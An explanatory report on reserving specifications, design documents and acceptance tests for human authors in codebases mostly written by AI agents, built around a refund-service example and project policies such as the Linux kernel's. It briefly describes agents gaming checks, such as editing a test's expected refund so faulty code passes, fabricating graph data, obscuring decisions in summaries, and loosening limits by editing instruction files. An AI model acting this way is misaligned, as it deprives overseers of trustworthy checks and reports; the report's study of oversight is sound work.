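# Reserving human-written specifications, design documents and tests in codebases written mostly by AI

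## What it means to reserve a file for human authors

Reserving a file for human authors means adopting a project rule that only people may write it, while AI writes much of the rest. The practice applies to software projects that use coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. The usual candidates are the specification (what the software must do, against which people can judge the code), the design documents (how the team means to build it, and why) and the acceptance tests (executable checks that the software meets the specification). A team reserves these files so that it can check the agents' work against something the agents did not write. Agents may still read a reserved file unless the team also hides it.

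The rule can be written in one line, but it is harder to judge whether a team follows it. That depends on who composed the text, and a codebase holds only indirect evidence of authorship. This evidence may or may not accumulate as a change moves from a request to the finished product.

### A refund service

Take an online shop with a small service that pays customers back. Four engineers look after it, several coding agents do most of the programming, and the files sit in four places:

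- `spec/refunds.md` is the specification, a page of ordinary prose. So far it contains one rule: a refund never exceeds the amount paid.
- `design/` holds the design documents.
- `tests/acceptance/` holds the acceptance tests.
- `src/` holds the program itself.

The engineers want people to write the specification, the design documents and the acceptance tests. They are happy to leave `src/` to the agents.

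### From task to merge

All of these files are kept in a repository, a project's folder together with the history of every change to it. Most teams record that history with a program called Git and put a shared copy on a hosting service such as GitHub. The history consists of commits, which are saved sets of changes to one or more files, each stored with a message, a date, an author's name and email address, and an identifier computed from the contents.

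Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, traced a bug in Intel's librealsense project to a commit in which GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had replaced a plain number with a named constant without defining it. A human maintainer committed the missing definition more than three weeks later. Anyone can look up both commits and see which lines changed and under whose name.

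People and agents usually work on a branch, a separate line of commits, rather than directly on the version that customers use. The main branch stays unchanged until the work is ready.

Suppose one of the four engineers asks an agent to make the program also refund the delivery charge when a customer returns a whole order. The agent searches the repository, reads `spec/refunds.md`, starts a branch and edits a file in `src/`. Then it runs the acceptance tests. One of them checks that a customer who paid £40 for goods with free delivery gets £40 back. The agent's first attempt adds the standard £5 delivery charge to every refund, so the program returns £45 and the test fails. The agent reads the error message, changes the code to refund the delivery charge only if the customer paid it, and runs the tests again. They pass, and the agent commits the change.

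Next the agent opens a pull request, which is a request on the hosting service to merge the branch's commits into the main branch. It shows the changed lines, called the diff, and lets people comment, ask for revisions or approve. Opening it also starts continuous integration, in which a server builds the project from scratch and runs the tests on the proposed change, so that nobody has to rely on results from the agent's own machine. If the tests pass and the required approvals are in, a person or an automatic process merges the change into the main branch.

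Correcting the code in `src/` would have made the failing test pass, but so would changing the expected refund in the test file from £40 to £45. Continuous integration would not have caught the edited test on its own, because it normally runs the tests as they appear in the proposed change, even if they have been altered. A reviewer would have seen a one-digit difference in the diff.

The need to reserve files for human authors is fairly new. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its own work in *When AI builds itself*. Between 2023 and 2025, people there had chatbots generate short snippets and copied them into text editors, so a person placed every line. Agents that edit whole files came next, and today's agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Once software can write to any file in the repository, a team that wants people to write certain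 files has to make that a rule.

### How much AI writes, and how much people steer

AI now generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written…*. Human developers review this code. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. One Anthropic employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

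Both companies build these models and are probably ahead of most firms in using them. The evidence for other firms is weaker. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the company Sonar of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. These estimates are self-reported, and the share across the whole industry has not been measured.

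Any such percentage also depends on what is counted. The AI safety group Redwood Research asks in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* whether the total should include scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. The percentages cover only code, so they don't show who writes specifications and design documents, which are mostly prose.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI is automating some components of that work, according to the report, but humans remain involved.

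Other laboratories describe a similar division of labour, though they measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers running coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" about a quarter of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

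For someone setting up a reservation, continued human involvement is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes both an engineer who wrote half of a change and one who typed a single sentence of instructions and read the result. That difference may not matter much in `src/`, but it is what matters most in a reserved file such as `spec/refunds.md`.

### Authored, approved, answerable

"Keeping a human in the loop" can mean that a person wrote the text, approved it, or is answerable for it. Teams tend to talk about these as a single requirement, but a file can meet any one of them without meeting the others. A few ways of adding text to the refund specification illustrate this.

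| How a sentence gets into `spec/refunds.md` | Did a person write it? | Did a person approve it? | Is a person answerable for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes it, and a colleague reads and merges it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent drafts it, and an engineer reads and merges it | No | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer writes it straight into the main branch | Yes | No second person did | Yes |
| An agent drafts it, an AI reviewer passes it, and it merges automatically | No | No | Only if the team has named somebody in advance |

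A text is human-authored if a person composed it rather than accepting what a model generated. An engineer who reads an agent's summary of the old code, closes it and then writes a rule from her own understanding has authored that rule, but she would not have authored it by retyping a model's paragraph word for word. A good deal of ordinary work falls between these cases, such as a spelling correction by an agent or a model's draft that a person rewrites line by line, and a team has to decide how to count it.

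A rule that only requires a person to write a file does not settle whether that person may use AI assistance. Liu and colleagues describe a commit that removed a security weakness Copilot had introduced into a project called hysteria2. They credit the fix to a human developer in the text but call it Copilot-assisted in the caption beside the code. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer can write a fix with Copilot's help.

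A text is human-approved if a person accepted it, whoever or whatever wrote it. The large laboratories describe this condition for their own code. Engineers must approve Google's 75%, and at Anthropic the engineer is "directing and reviewing, rather than typing". Reserving a file for human authors is a stricter requirement than either company claims to follow in general.

A practical advantage of approval is that the hosting service records who clicked the button and when. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) begins with a familiar case in which the agent has finished, the tests pass and the diff is compact, yet the available record may not establish whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. The problem is worse with long diffs. An engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, writing for Google Cloud, describes working with an agent for days and ending up with a pull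 request so large that "no single reviewer could grasp it all". When the team tried to split it, each piece had to wait for another to merge.

Reviewers still push back on agents' code, at least on average. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. Reviewers' time has become the scarce resource, which matters for any rule that relies on approval alone.

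The word "reviewed" can also be ambiguous. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it can merge. This seems useful, since the company's analysis of past incidents on claude.ai found that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. But in a project that works this way, a note that a change passed review no longer implies that a person looked at it, so a team that means human approval has to specify that.

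Somebody is answerable for `spec/refunds.md` if the team will turn to that person when the rule proves wrong or the shop pays out too much. The team can settle this before anyone writes the file, and the answerable person need not have written or approved a given line, so answerability is the easiest of the conditions to satisfy on paper. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where control exists. If agents can change the specification without the responsible engineer ever seeing the change, putting her name on it lets the other three know whom to blame but does not protect the file.

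In this report, reserving a file means requiring a human to write it. A team may also require a second person's approval and name someone responsible for the file, and often should, but neither replaces human authorship.

### How a reservation breaks

**An agent edits the file.** Sometimes this is an accident. An engineer asks for "order total" to become "amount paid" throughout the project, and the agent changes the words in `spec/refunds.md` along with the variable names in `src/`. Or an agent runs a formatting tool over the whole repository and commits the result. In other cases the agent edits the file to complete its task, as when it changes £40 to £45 in the acceptance test so that the faulty code passes. The two kinds of edit differ greatly in the harm they do, but in both the reserved file appears in the diff. If the commit carries the agent's own name, anyone who checks can see that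 the agent changed the file.

**A person pastes in model output.** An engineer needs to add a rule about expired cards. She asks a chatbot for a paragraph, finds it reasonable and commits it to `spec/refunds.md` under her own name. No agent touched the repository, the commit comes from the right account, a colleague approves it, and every automatic check passes, yet nobody on the team wrote the rule. This case is awkward for a reserved file because the breach happens before Git has anything to record. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AI use "may leave no reliable trace", and they limit their study to commits where it did leave one.

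**A change goes in under the wrong identity.** Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the machine and does not check them, so an agent running on an engineer's laptop with her settings can produce commits that look like hers. To find AI-authored commits, Liu and colleagues searched for four signs: the account that pushed the change, the author's name, the author's email address, and a "Co-authored-by" trailer (a structured line at the end of the commit message). Their method cannot distinguish an agent's commit from a person's if the commit shows none of these signs.

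The commit history can also credit an agent with text that a human wrote. For example, an engineer writes a paragraph of the specification herself, then asks an agent to commit it and open the pull request, and the agent adds its usual co-author line. This makes it look as if the agent broke the rule against editing the file. Even a few such errors can do a lot of damage, because anyone looking for agents' edits to the reserved files starts by filtering on the recorded author.

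## Why a person should write it, and when approval is enough

Teams have four main reasons for wanting a person to write a specification or an acceptance test rather than approve an agent's draft. The text should not repeat the code's mistakes, somebody on the team should understand the decisions in it, somebody should be accountable for it, and the company may want to own the copyright. Only copyright strictly requires a human author, and approval is enough for accountability. An approver can in principle also keep the code's mistakes out of the text and understand its decisions, but only by doing much of the work that writing it would have required.

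### Independence

So far the refund specification contains one rule, that a refund never exceeds the amount paid. Suppose a customer pays £40 for two items, returns one and gets £15 back, then asks for a refund on the whole order. An agent that takes the rule as a limit on each refund will write code that pays out another £40. If the same agent also writes the acceptance test, it will probably check one refund at a time, and the test will pass. The shop has now refunded £55 on a £40 order. The agent based both the code and the test on the same misreading, with none of the cheating that agents sometimes do. An engineer who meant the rule to limit the total might well have tested two refunds in a row.

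In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe two failures of this general kind at Idaho National Laboratory. They used coding agents to add validation cases to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion reactor. These cases compare the program's output with published measurements.

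In one case, Claude Code was translating a published model into TMAP8's format and left out a term describing how radiation damage heals at high temperatures, because the original paper was ambiguous about it. The simulation therefore overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Finding the omission took human review and extensive testing, since automated checks alone did not expose it.

In the other case, the researchers asked OpenAI's Codex to read experimental data off a published graph. It captured some of the complex trends but missed some points and made up others, without flagging any uncertainty. The team then digitised the graph by hand. This failure is the more worrying of the two for anyone considering letting agents write acceptance tests, because the data were the standard for judging the simulation. If nobody had checked the numbers against the graph, the team could have tuned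 a sound model to fit invented measurements.

The term was missing because the agent closely followed a source that omitted it. The agent would presumably do the same with a gap in a specification that a person wrote, so a human author does not guarantee correct code. A separate author helps to catch code that misreads the specification, but does much less to catch errors in the specification itself.

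Working separately doesn't make people's mistakes independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. At the time, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote on the outputs, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. The versions were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent.

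Models' errors overlap in a similar way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Those models are old by now, and answering test questions is not the same as writing code, but the result is a reason not to treat a second model as a fully independent check. A person's mistakes probably overlap less with a model's than another model's do, but this is a reasonable assumption that neither experiment tested.

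Independence requires somebody to work out the right answer before seeing the agent's. An author does this automatically. An approver can do it too, by writing down what the customer with two refunds should get before opening the agent's draft. An approver who starts with the draft is likely to read the rule the way the agent did, so their approval adds little independence.

### Understanding

An engineer writing a rule about repeated refunds has to decide whether the limit applies to each refund or to the total. She may then notice that she also has to decide whether a gift voucher counts as payment. If she instead reads "Refunds must not exceed the original payment" in an agent's draft, she can agree with it without noticing either question.

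The computer scientist Peter Naur made the classic version of this argument in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. He held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with. He called this understanding a theory, and thought that code and documentation could never fully convey it. In his main example, one group had written a compiler and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, extensive documentation and the first group's advice, but in several cases it proposed patches instead of using facilities the compiler already had. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simpler solutions.

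If Naur was right, a team that accepts an agent's design document gets the document but not the theory. His argument also implies that reserving documents for human writers has limits. The engineer who writes `spec/refunds.md` will understand it better than the three colleagues who only read it, so a team that wants everyone to understand the rules has to share the writing. Naur was talking about programs, so he would presumably also expect engineers who leave `src/` to the agents to lose their understanding of the code, however carefully they write the specification.

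*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on a related question, how much people learn when AI helps them with the work. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years, to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs, but not on writing code.

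The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. That gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one that large in about one in a hundred experiments. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

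Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use and found that three preserved learning, and that all three kept people thinking. This part of the study is weaker evidence because participants chose how to work, so those who asked conceptual questions might have learned more whatever tools they had.

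The experiment supports the argument for writing specifications by hand only indirectly. Participants coded with an unfamiliar library, under time pressure, using a chatbot that is now several generations old, and took the quiz immediately afterwards. Writing a specification for a business you already know is a different activity. The long-term effects are also unknown. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data cannot settle whether AI erodes skills across the population, because companies' usage records show which tasks people do with AI but not what they could do without it.

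So a person doesn't strictly have to write the rules to understand them. An approver who questions each rule, asks the agent why it chose one reading over another and works through a few cases may understand the rules nearly as well as an author would. But the record of an approval doesn't show whether the approver did any of this. Relying on the agent's own account of its work is also risky. Bhave and colleagues kept logs of their sessions with agents and found that AI-generated summaries of the logs abbreviated or obscured how the agents had made their decisions.

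### Answerability

The Linux kernel bases its AI policy on answerability. Every patch needs a Signed-off-by line with the contributor's name, which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about the right to submit the change. The contributor accepts that the contribution and the record of it are public, and certifies that one of three things is true: they wrote the change, at least in part, and may release it under the project's licence; the change builds on earlier work whose licence allows this; or they are passing on, unmodified, something that another person has already certified. A person can therefore honestly sign off a patch that somebody else wrote.

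Under Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI may help to write a patch but must never add the sign-off, because "only humans can legally certify" the certificate. The person who submits the patch has four duties:

- to review all the AI-generated code
- to make sure that it complies with the kernel's licensing requirements
- to add their own sign-off
- to take full responsibility for the contribution

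The policy also sets out a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. The assistant should try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, and stop if the bug isn't real. Otherwise it should write a fix, build and check it, and state plainly anything it could not test. It should then leave the result for a person to review, and "must never send anything itself".

A companion document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. They should explain which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested it, and should include the prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code. Maintainers, who decide what enters each part of the kernel, may treat such a patch like any other, ask for extra testing, review it after human-written work or reject it outright.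 The guidelines exempt spelling corrections, renamed variables and automatic reformatting, but they do apply to a file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up by hand.

The policy came out of the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 senior developers. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the meeting settled on human accountability, a ban on purely machine-generated submissions, and disclosure of tools. The kernel documentation shipped with Linux 7.0 implemented disclosure with an Assisted-by line that named the AI tool and model.

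The Linux kernel still holds people accountable for the patches they submit, but it no longer requires them to disclose AI use with an Assisted-by line. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle up to its seventh release candidate carried the line, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, told the October 2026 summit to enforce the requirement or drop it, and attendees agreed to drop it. The change had not yet gone through a week later, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), but the current policy no longer contains the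 requirement. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and attendees suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

One maintainer half-joked that the kernel should have a Not-assisted-by line instead of Assisted-by, and another said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. This is arguably the better design for a reserved file. Many people were embarrassed to disclose AI assistance, so a missing Assisted-by line didn't show that they had worked without it. If the rule required a line stating "I wrote this myself", authors could still break it, but they would have to lie to do so instead of just leaving a line out.

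Answerability is stricter in nuclear engineering, where the American quality standard for nuclear facilities, NQA-1, requires someone other than the originator of a piece of work to verify it. Bhave and colleagues apply the standard to coding agents and treat the human who directs the work as its author, however much of it the agent produced. They also hold that no AI system, even an agent whose job is to find faults, can serve as the independent reviewer.

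Counting the engineer who prompts the agent as the author closes a loophole. If the agent counted as the originator, she would be "somebody other than the originator" and could verify her own project. Under Bhave and colleagues' reading, an engineer who has an agent draft a refund rule needs one of her three colleagues to check it. In this report's terms, she is answerable for the rule but has not written it. On this reading, even a standard for nuclear software requires two people to take responsibility for the text but does not require either of them to write it.

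To be answerable for the work, a person therefore has to approve it but doesn't have to write it. The approval must actually come from that person, and an agent with access to an engineer's account may be able to approve changes as her.

### Copyright

US copyright law protects only what humans create. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, when it upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had listed a machine as the sole author. Under the Office's guidance, somebody who puts AI-generated text into a longer work should claim only the human-authored portions and any creative selection and arrangement of the whole (quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux*, 2026). In January 2025 the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over a model's output to count as its authors.

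Copyright is the one argument for human writing where approval is clearly not enough. An engineer who accepts a model's paragraph unchanged has no copyright in its wording, however carefully she read it. If she rewrites the paragraph, she may have a claim to what she added.

LPAR, a personal blog, goes further than the guidance. It argues that once nobody can tell which parts of the Linux kernel came from AI, nobody can claim US copyright in it, and companies will be free to distribute modified versions without sharing their source code. The kernel's licence, the GPL, requires them to share it, but relies on copyright to enforce this. But code that people wrote remains theirs whether or not anyone has labelled the rest, although missing records could make it harder to prove who wrote what. LPAR also acknowledges that the courts have not settled the matter.

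Some projects take the legal risk seriously enough to restrict AI. Gentoo, another Linux-based project, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, an operating system, classes generated code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it, as It's FOSS reports.

For the refund service, copyright is a poor reason to reserve any file for human authors. Copyright protects a specification's wording, not its rules, so a competitor could adopt the same refund policy in its own words. A shop that never publishes `spec/refunds.md` can protect it by keeping it secret. Copyright matters more to an open-source project whose licence depends on it, or to a company that sells its specifications, but they would have just as much reason to worry about copyright in `src/`.

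### The case for letting agents write it

Some teams instead accept only code written by AI. Stack (2026), in *Humans Architect The System, AI Writes The Code*, describes his own five-person company, where agents write every line of code and nobody merges a pull request that a human wrote. The company also rejects code from outsiders, because Stack doesn't think he can reliably tell a well-formed contribution from a hostile one. It still accepts their bug reports, ideas and design proposals.

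For each request, one agent proposes a plan and another criticizes it, for up to five rounds. If they still disagree, a person decides. An agent then writes the code, which has to pass five checks, including a code review, a security review and an adversarial review. If it passes them all, the pull request can be merged automatically. Before releasing the finished program, the company installs it in a separate repository and tries it out as a user would. In the 30 days before Stack's talk, the company shipped 217 issues, with a median of 1.6 hours from triage to release.

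These figures measure speed and volume, not how often the released changes were wrong. Wherever agents check other agents' plans and code, a misreading could pass through several checks in a row. Stack's process is still largely compatible with reserving files. His bottleneck is now deciding what to build, and he says agents can take on more of the code only when humans make the system's intent explicit. A team could adopt his rule for `src/` and still reserve `spec/`. The two approaches differ mainly over the file of constraints that governs the agents. At Stack's company, agents may propose updates to that file, whereas a strict reservation would have a person write every change to it.

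Linus Torvalds, the creator and leader of Linux, objects to any rule of the form "don't use AI for X". When another developer argued during the Assisted-by debate that the kernel still needed clear expectations about AI, Torvalds replied sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers and write everything in assembly language. He thinks the important thing is whether people understand what they submit.

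Another objection is that a reservation may be hard to enforce. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, called a ban on AI-written code "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", as the Linux news site LWN reported. Bhave and colleagues similarly expect that prohibiting AI in scientific software would lead people to hide their use of it. A reservation is far narrower than a ban, and four engineers who work together can agree on a rule more easily than thousands of strangers can. But a reservation is no easier to enforce against an engineer who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph. She may well do so if she thinks the rule is pointless, so a team should at least be able to explain why each file is on the list.

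A more radical objection, that models now write better specifications than people do, may well be right about completeness. Models quickly list cases that a tired engineer would miss, such as an expired card or two refund requests that arrive at the same moment. But a complete specification can still differ from what the business wants. For example, whether to refund delivery charges is the shop's choice, and a model that fills the gap with a sensible default makes that choice for the shop. The agents at Idaho also tended to overcomplicate. In the second validation case, the agent recommended modelling a thin oxide layer as a separate region, and the researchers soon replaced this with a simpler approach. Newer models may do better, but a team can get much of the benefit by asking an agent to list open questions and having a person write the answers.

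Writing by hand also takes time. Bhave and colleagues estimate that a comparable validation case used to take an experienced contributor four or five days, while a developer who barely knew the physical model finished one with an agent in about six hours. They stress that the comparison was not controlled, and most of the savings came from formatting, plotting and similar chores. Prose rules for refunds are short, so using an agent to write them would save less time.

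The most persuasive case for approval comes from people who demand a lot of the approver. Brooks (2026), in *What should an AI policy actually govern?*, a guide from the software company Red Hat, puts human accountability ahead of banning particular tools. Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, accepts code written by AI but expects the developer who submits it to prove that it works. The developer must run the program, see it work correctly, and include an automated test that fails if somebody removes the change. Willison considers it a dereliction of duty to skip this and leave reviewers to find the problems.

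His standard works well for `src/`, because an engineer can test the code whoever wrote it. She can place a £40 order, return it twice and see what the program pays out. She can't run a specification. She can only compare it with what the shop wants, which is impossible if nobody has worked that out yet. Approval is enough for a specification when the decisions already exist outside the agent's draft, for instance in a contract or a returns policy that the shop's managers wrote. If the draft would be the first place anyone makes those decisions, a person should write it.

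## Choosing which files to reserve and how strictly

If a team doesn't decide who writes its specifications, its agents will probably write them. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had one week to build an application with coding agents. Each part of the system needed a dated specification, committed before the code, but the assignment didn't say that students had to write it themselves. One student's entire request was "you can write the spec". Agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications, students declared only three as handwritten, and the rest had no stated origin.

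These students had a tight deadline and a target of 100,000 lines of code, so a professional team might take more care. But some popular tools encourage the same habit. With GitHub's Spec Kit, the agent drafts the specification from a high-level description and the developer reviews it.

A team can list the candidate files, ask five questions about each, and pick one of four levels of strictness.

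### Five questions

The usual candidates are specifications, design documents and acceptance tests. Three others are easy to overlook: agent instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents load at the start of a session; merge-gate settings, which determine the checks a change must pass before it is merged into the main branch; and messages between contributors, such as issues, pull request descriptions and review comments.

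For each candidate, the team should ask:

1. Does it state intent, meaning a decision that nobody could work out from the code?
2. Do people judge other work by it?
3. Is it small enough for people to write?
4. How often does it change?
5. Would anyone notice a breach?

There is a reason to reserve a file for human authors if it states intent or serves as a standard for other work. The amount of work this takes depends on the file's size and how often it changes. If nobody would notice an AI editing a reserved file, the rule relies on trust.

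| Candidate | States intent? | Do people judge other work by it? | Small enough? | How often does it change? | Would anyone notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes | Usually | When the rules change | Agents' edits, but not pasted text |
| Design documents | Partly | Sometimes | The decisions are, the details often aren't | With each large change | Agents' edits, but not pasted text |
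| Acceptance tests | Yes, by example | Yes | If there are few | With the specification | Agents' edits, but not pasted text |
| Agent instruction files | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Often, by small additions | Agents' edits, but not pasted text |
| Merge-gate settings | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Agents' edits, but not pasted text |
| Messages | Often | Sometimes | Yes | Constantly | Rarely |

**Size** is best measured across the whole set of files. The median specification in the student projects was 544 words, which a person could write in a morning. But the specifications totalled 261,353 words, or about 14,500 per pair, and the median student spent eight hours on the entire assignment. Handwritten specifications might well be shorter. The specifications that agents committed had a median of 677 words, compared with 197 for those of undeclared origin, though agents may have written some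 of the undeclared ones too.

**Frequency of change** can be misleading, since a file may rarely change only because everyone has forgotten it. Pinto and colleagues found that students revised just 12% of their specifications after they began implementing them, and suspect that the students seldom went back to the specifications. A team should therefore ask how often a file ought to change.

A breach is hardest to notice when someone pastes in a model's text. The Rust programming language's *LLM Usage Policy* admits that many of its clauses are unenforceable. It aims to "remove plausible deniability", so that contributors have to either follow the policy or break it knowingly. It also tells people not to go looking for violations, because writing style isn't evidence and suspicion tends to fall on neurodivergent people and those writing in a second language. So a rule can be worth having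 even if nobody can check compliance, but it doesn't prove that a human wrote the resulting file.

Some files are better reserved in part than in full. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) drew up guidelines from the answers of 860 Microsoft developers. A year later, they asked 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer whether they wanted to adopt the guidelines. Among those with an opinion, 84% wanted to prohibit AI from making or finalising consequential design decisions, such as inferring unstated requirements or deciding business logic. But 94% wanted AI to turn reviewed designs into other documents, such as implementation plans. For design documents, people could therefore write a short record of the decisions and the reasons for them, and agents could write the rest.

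Tests can be split in a similar way, with people writing the acceptance tests and the agent writing the many smaller tests that check individual functions. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compared tests that Claude wrote while developing a program called Extractor with the human-written tests of two mature open-source projects, Django and Pandas. Claude's tests matched them in quality, although the agent had only one person directing it and no independent reviewer. This suggests that a team would gain little from writing the smaller tests by hand. Acceptance tests are reserved because an agent may misread the specification, and the study doesn't show that the agent's own tests would catch that mistake.

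Agent instruction files are short enough to write by hand. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of them and found median lengths of about 335 to 535 words, depending on the tool. Developers mostly changed them by making frequent, small additions.

Better performance is a weak reason to reserve these files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) varied how Claude Code and Codex received such files over 288 runs on real tasks and found no measurable effect on whether the agents' code was correct. The experiment was too small to rule out differences of less than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

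A better reason is that these files set limits on what agents may do. Draft guidance from the Apache Software Foundation (ASF) describes `AGENTS.md` as the only place where a project can reliably tell an agent what it must not do. An agent that can edit the file can loosen those limits.

Some projects keep their agent instruction files small. According to OpenStack's *Agentic Coding*, the Nova project puts any convention that contributors must follow in ordinary documentation and uses the agent files mainly to direct agents there. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* limits `AGENTS.md` to 200 lines and recommends an automated check rather than a new instruction for a one-off problem.

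### Four levels

A team can then assign each file one of these levels, from strictest to loosest:

- *Hidden*: people write the file, and agents may not read it.
- *Human-written*: people write the file, and agents may read it.
- *Rewritten*: agents may propose text, but a person writes the final version.
- *Approved*: agents write the file, and a person approves it.

An approved file is not a reserved file, but it belongs on the list because it still needs a person's attention.

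Hiding a file makes most sense for tests, because an agent can't tailor its code to a test's inputs if it can't see them. But hidden tests slow debugging, since somebody has to explain each failure to the agent without revealing the test. Hiding the specification would defeat its purpose, because the agents have to build what it describes.

Human-written is the natural level for a specification because the author has to work out the rules, while agents can still read the file, point out contradictions and list open questions. This level requires more human writing than the looser ones, so it suits short files best.

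The rewritten level is useful when an agent can suggest options that people might miss, but rewriting is hard to distinguish from light editing. Under Rust's policy, text counts as created by a model if a model generated the original, however much a person edits it afterwards. A contributor may still read a model's solutions, learn from them and write something from scratch. Under Rust's *Agent instructions*, agents must not get around a ban by offering the same work as a "draft, template, or paste-ready outline".

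Even when an engineer really rewrites an agent's draft, the result can keep the agent's structure and assumptions. Linebender, a group of graphics projects, asks contributors to disclose code or documentation that follows a model's outline or plan. Pinto and colleagues suggest that students in their course commit their own draft before an agent edits it, so that the instructor can compare the versions. If an engineer is willing to write the first draft, the team may as well keep the file human-written and have the agent comment on it instead of editing it.

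Approval is enough when the important decisions already exist elsewhere, or when people can test the result. Projects disagree about which files this covers. Rust bans model-written documentation except for trivial changes, whereas LLVM, the compiler toolkit Rust's compiler relies on, accepts it if the contributor checks and edits it. *AfterVibe* (2026) argues that specifications should be the main thing people write, but also shows how to recover them automatically from a developer's sessions with an AI coding tool. A specification recovered this way would count only as approved, not as human-written, unless a person then rewrote it.

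People can easily underestimate how much work approval takes. Linebender's developers find that people overestimate how well they understand code when an agent took most of the initiative. In the student projects, the median student read only 30% of the generated code before committing it. *Beyond Banning AI* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of open-source projects' AI rules, says more generally that "cheaper generation does not mean cheaper review".

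### What projects reserve in practice

On 2 December 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed 30 open-source projects that ban AI contributions, up from 22 on 11 November. Anyone can suggest a project, so the rise may partly come from older bans that the catalogue added only recently. The bans differ in scope. The catalogue lists the ban at QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, as covering only code, while the ban at yt-dlp, a video downloader, also covers documentation, issues, artwork and translations.

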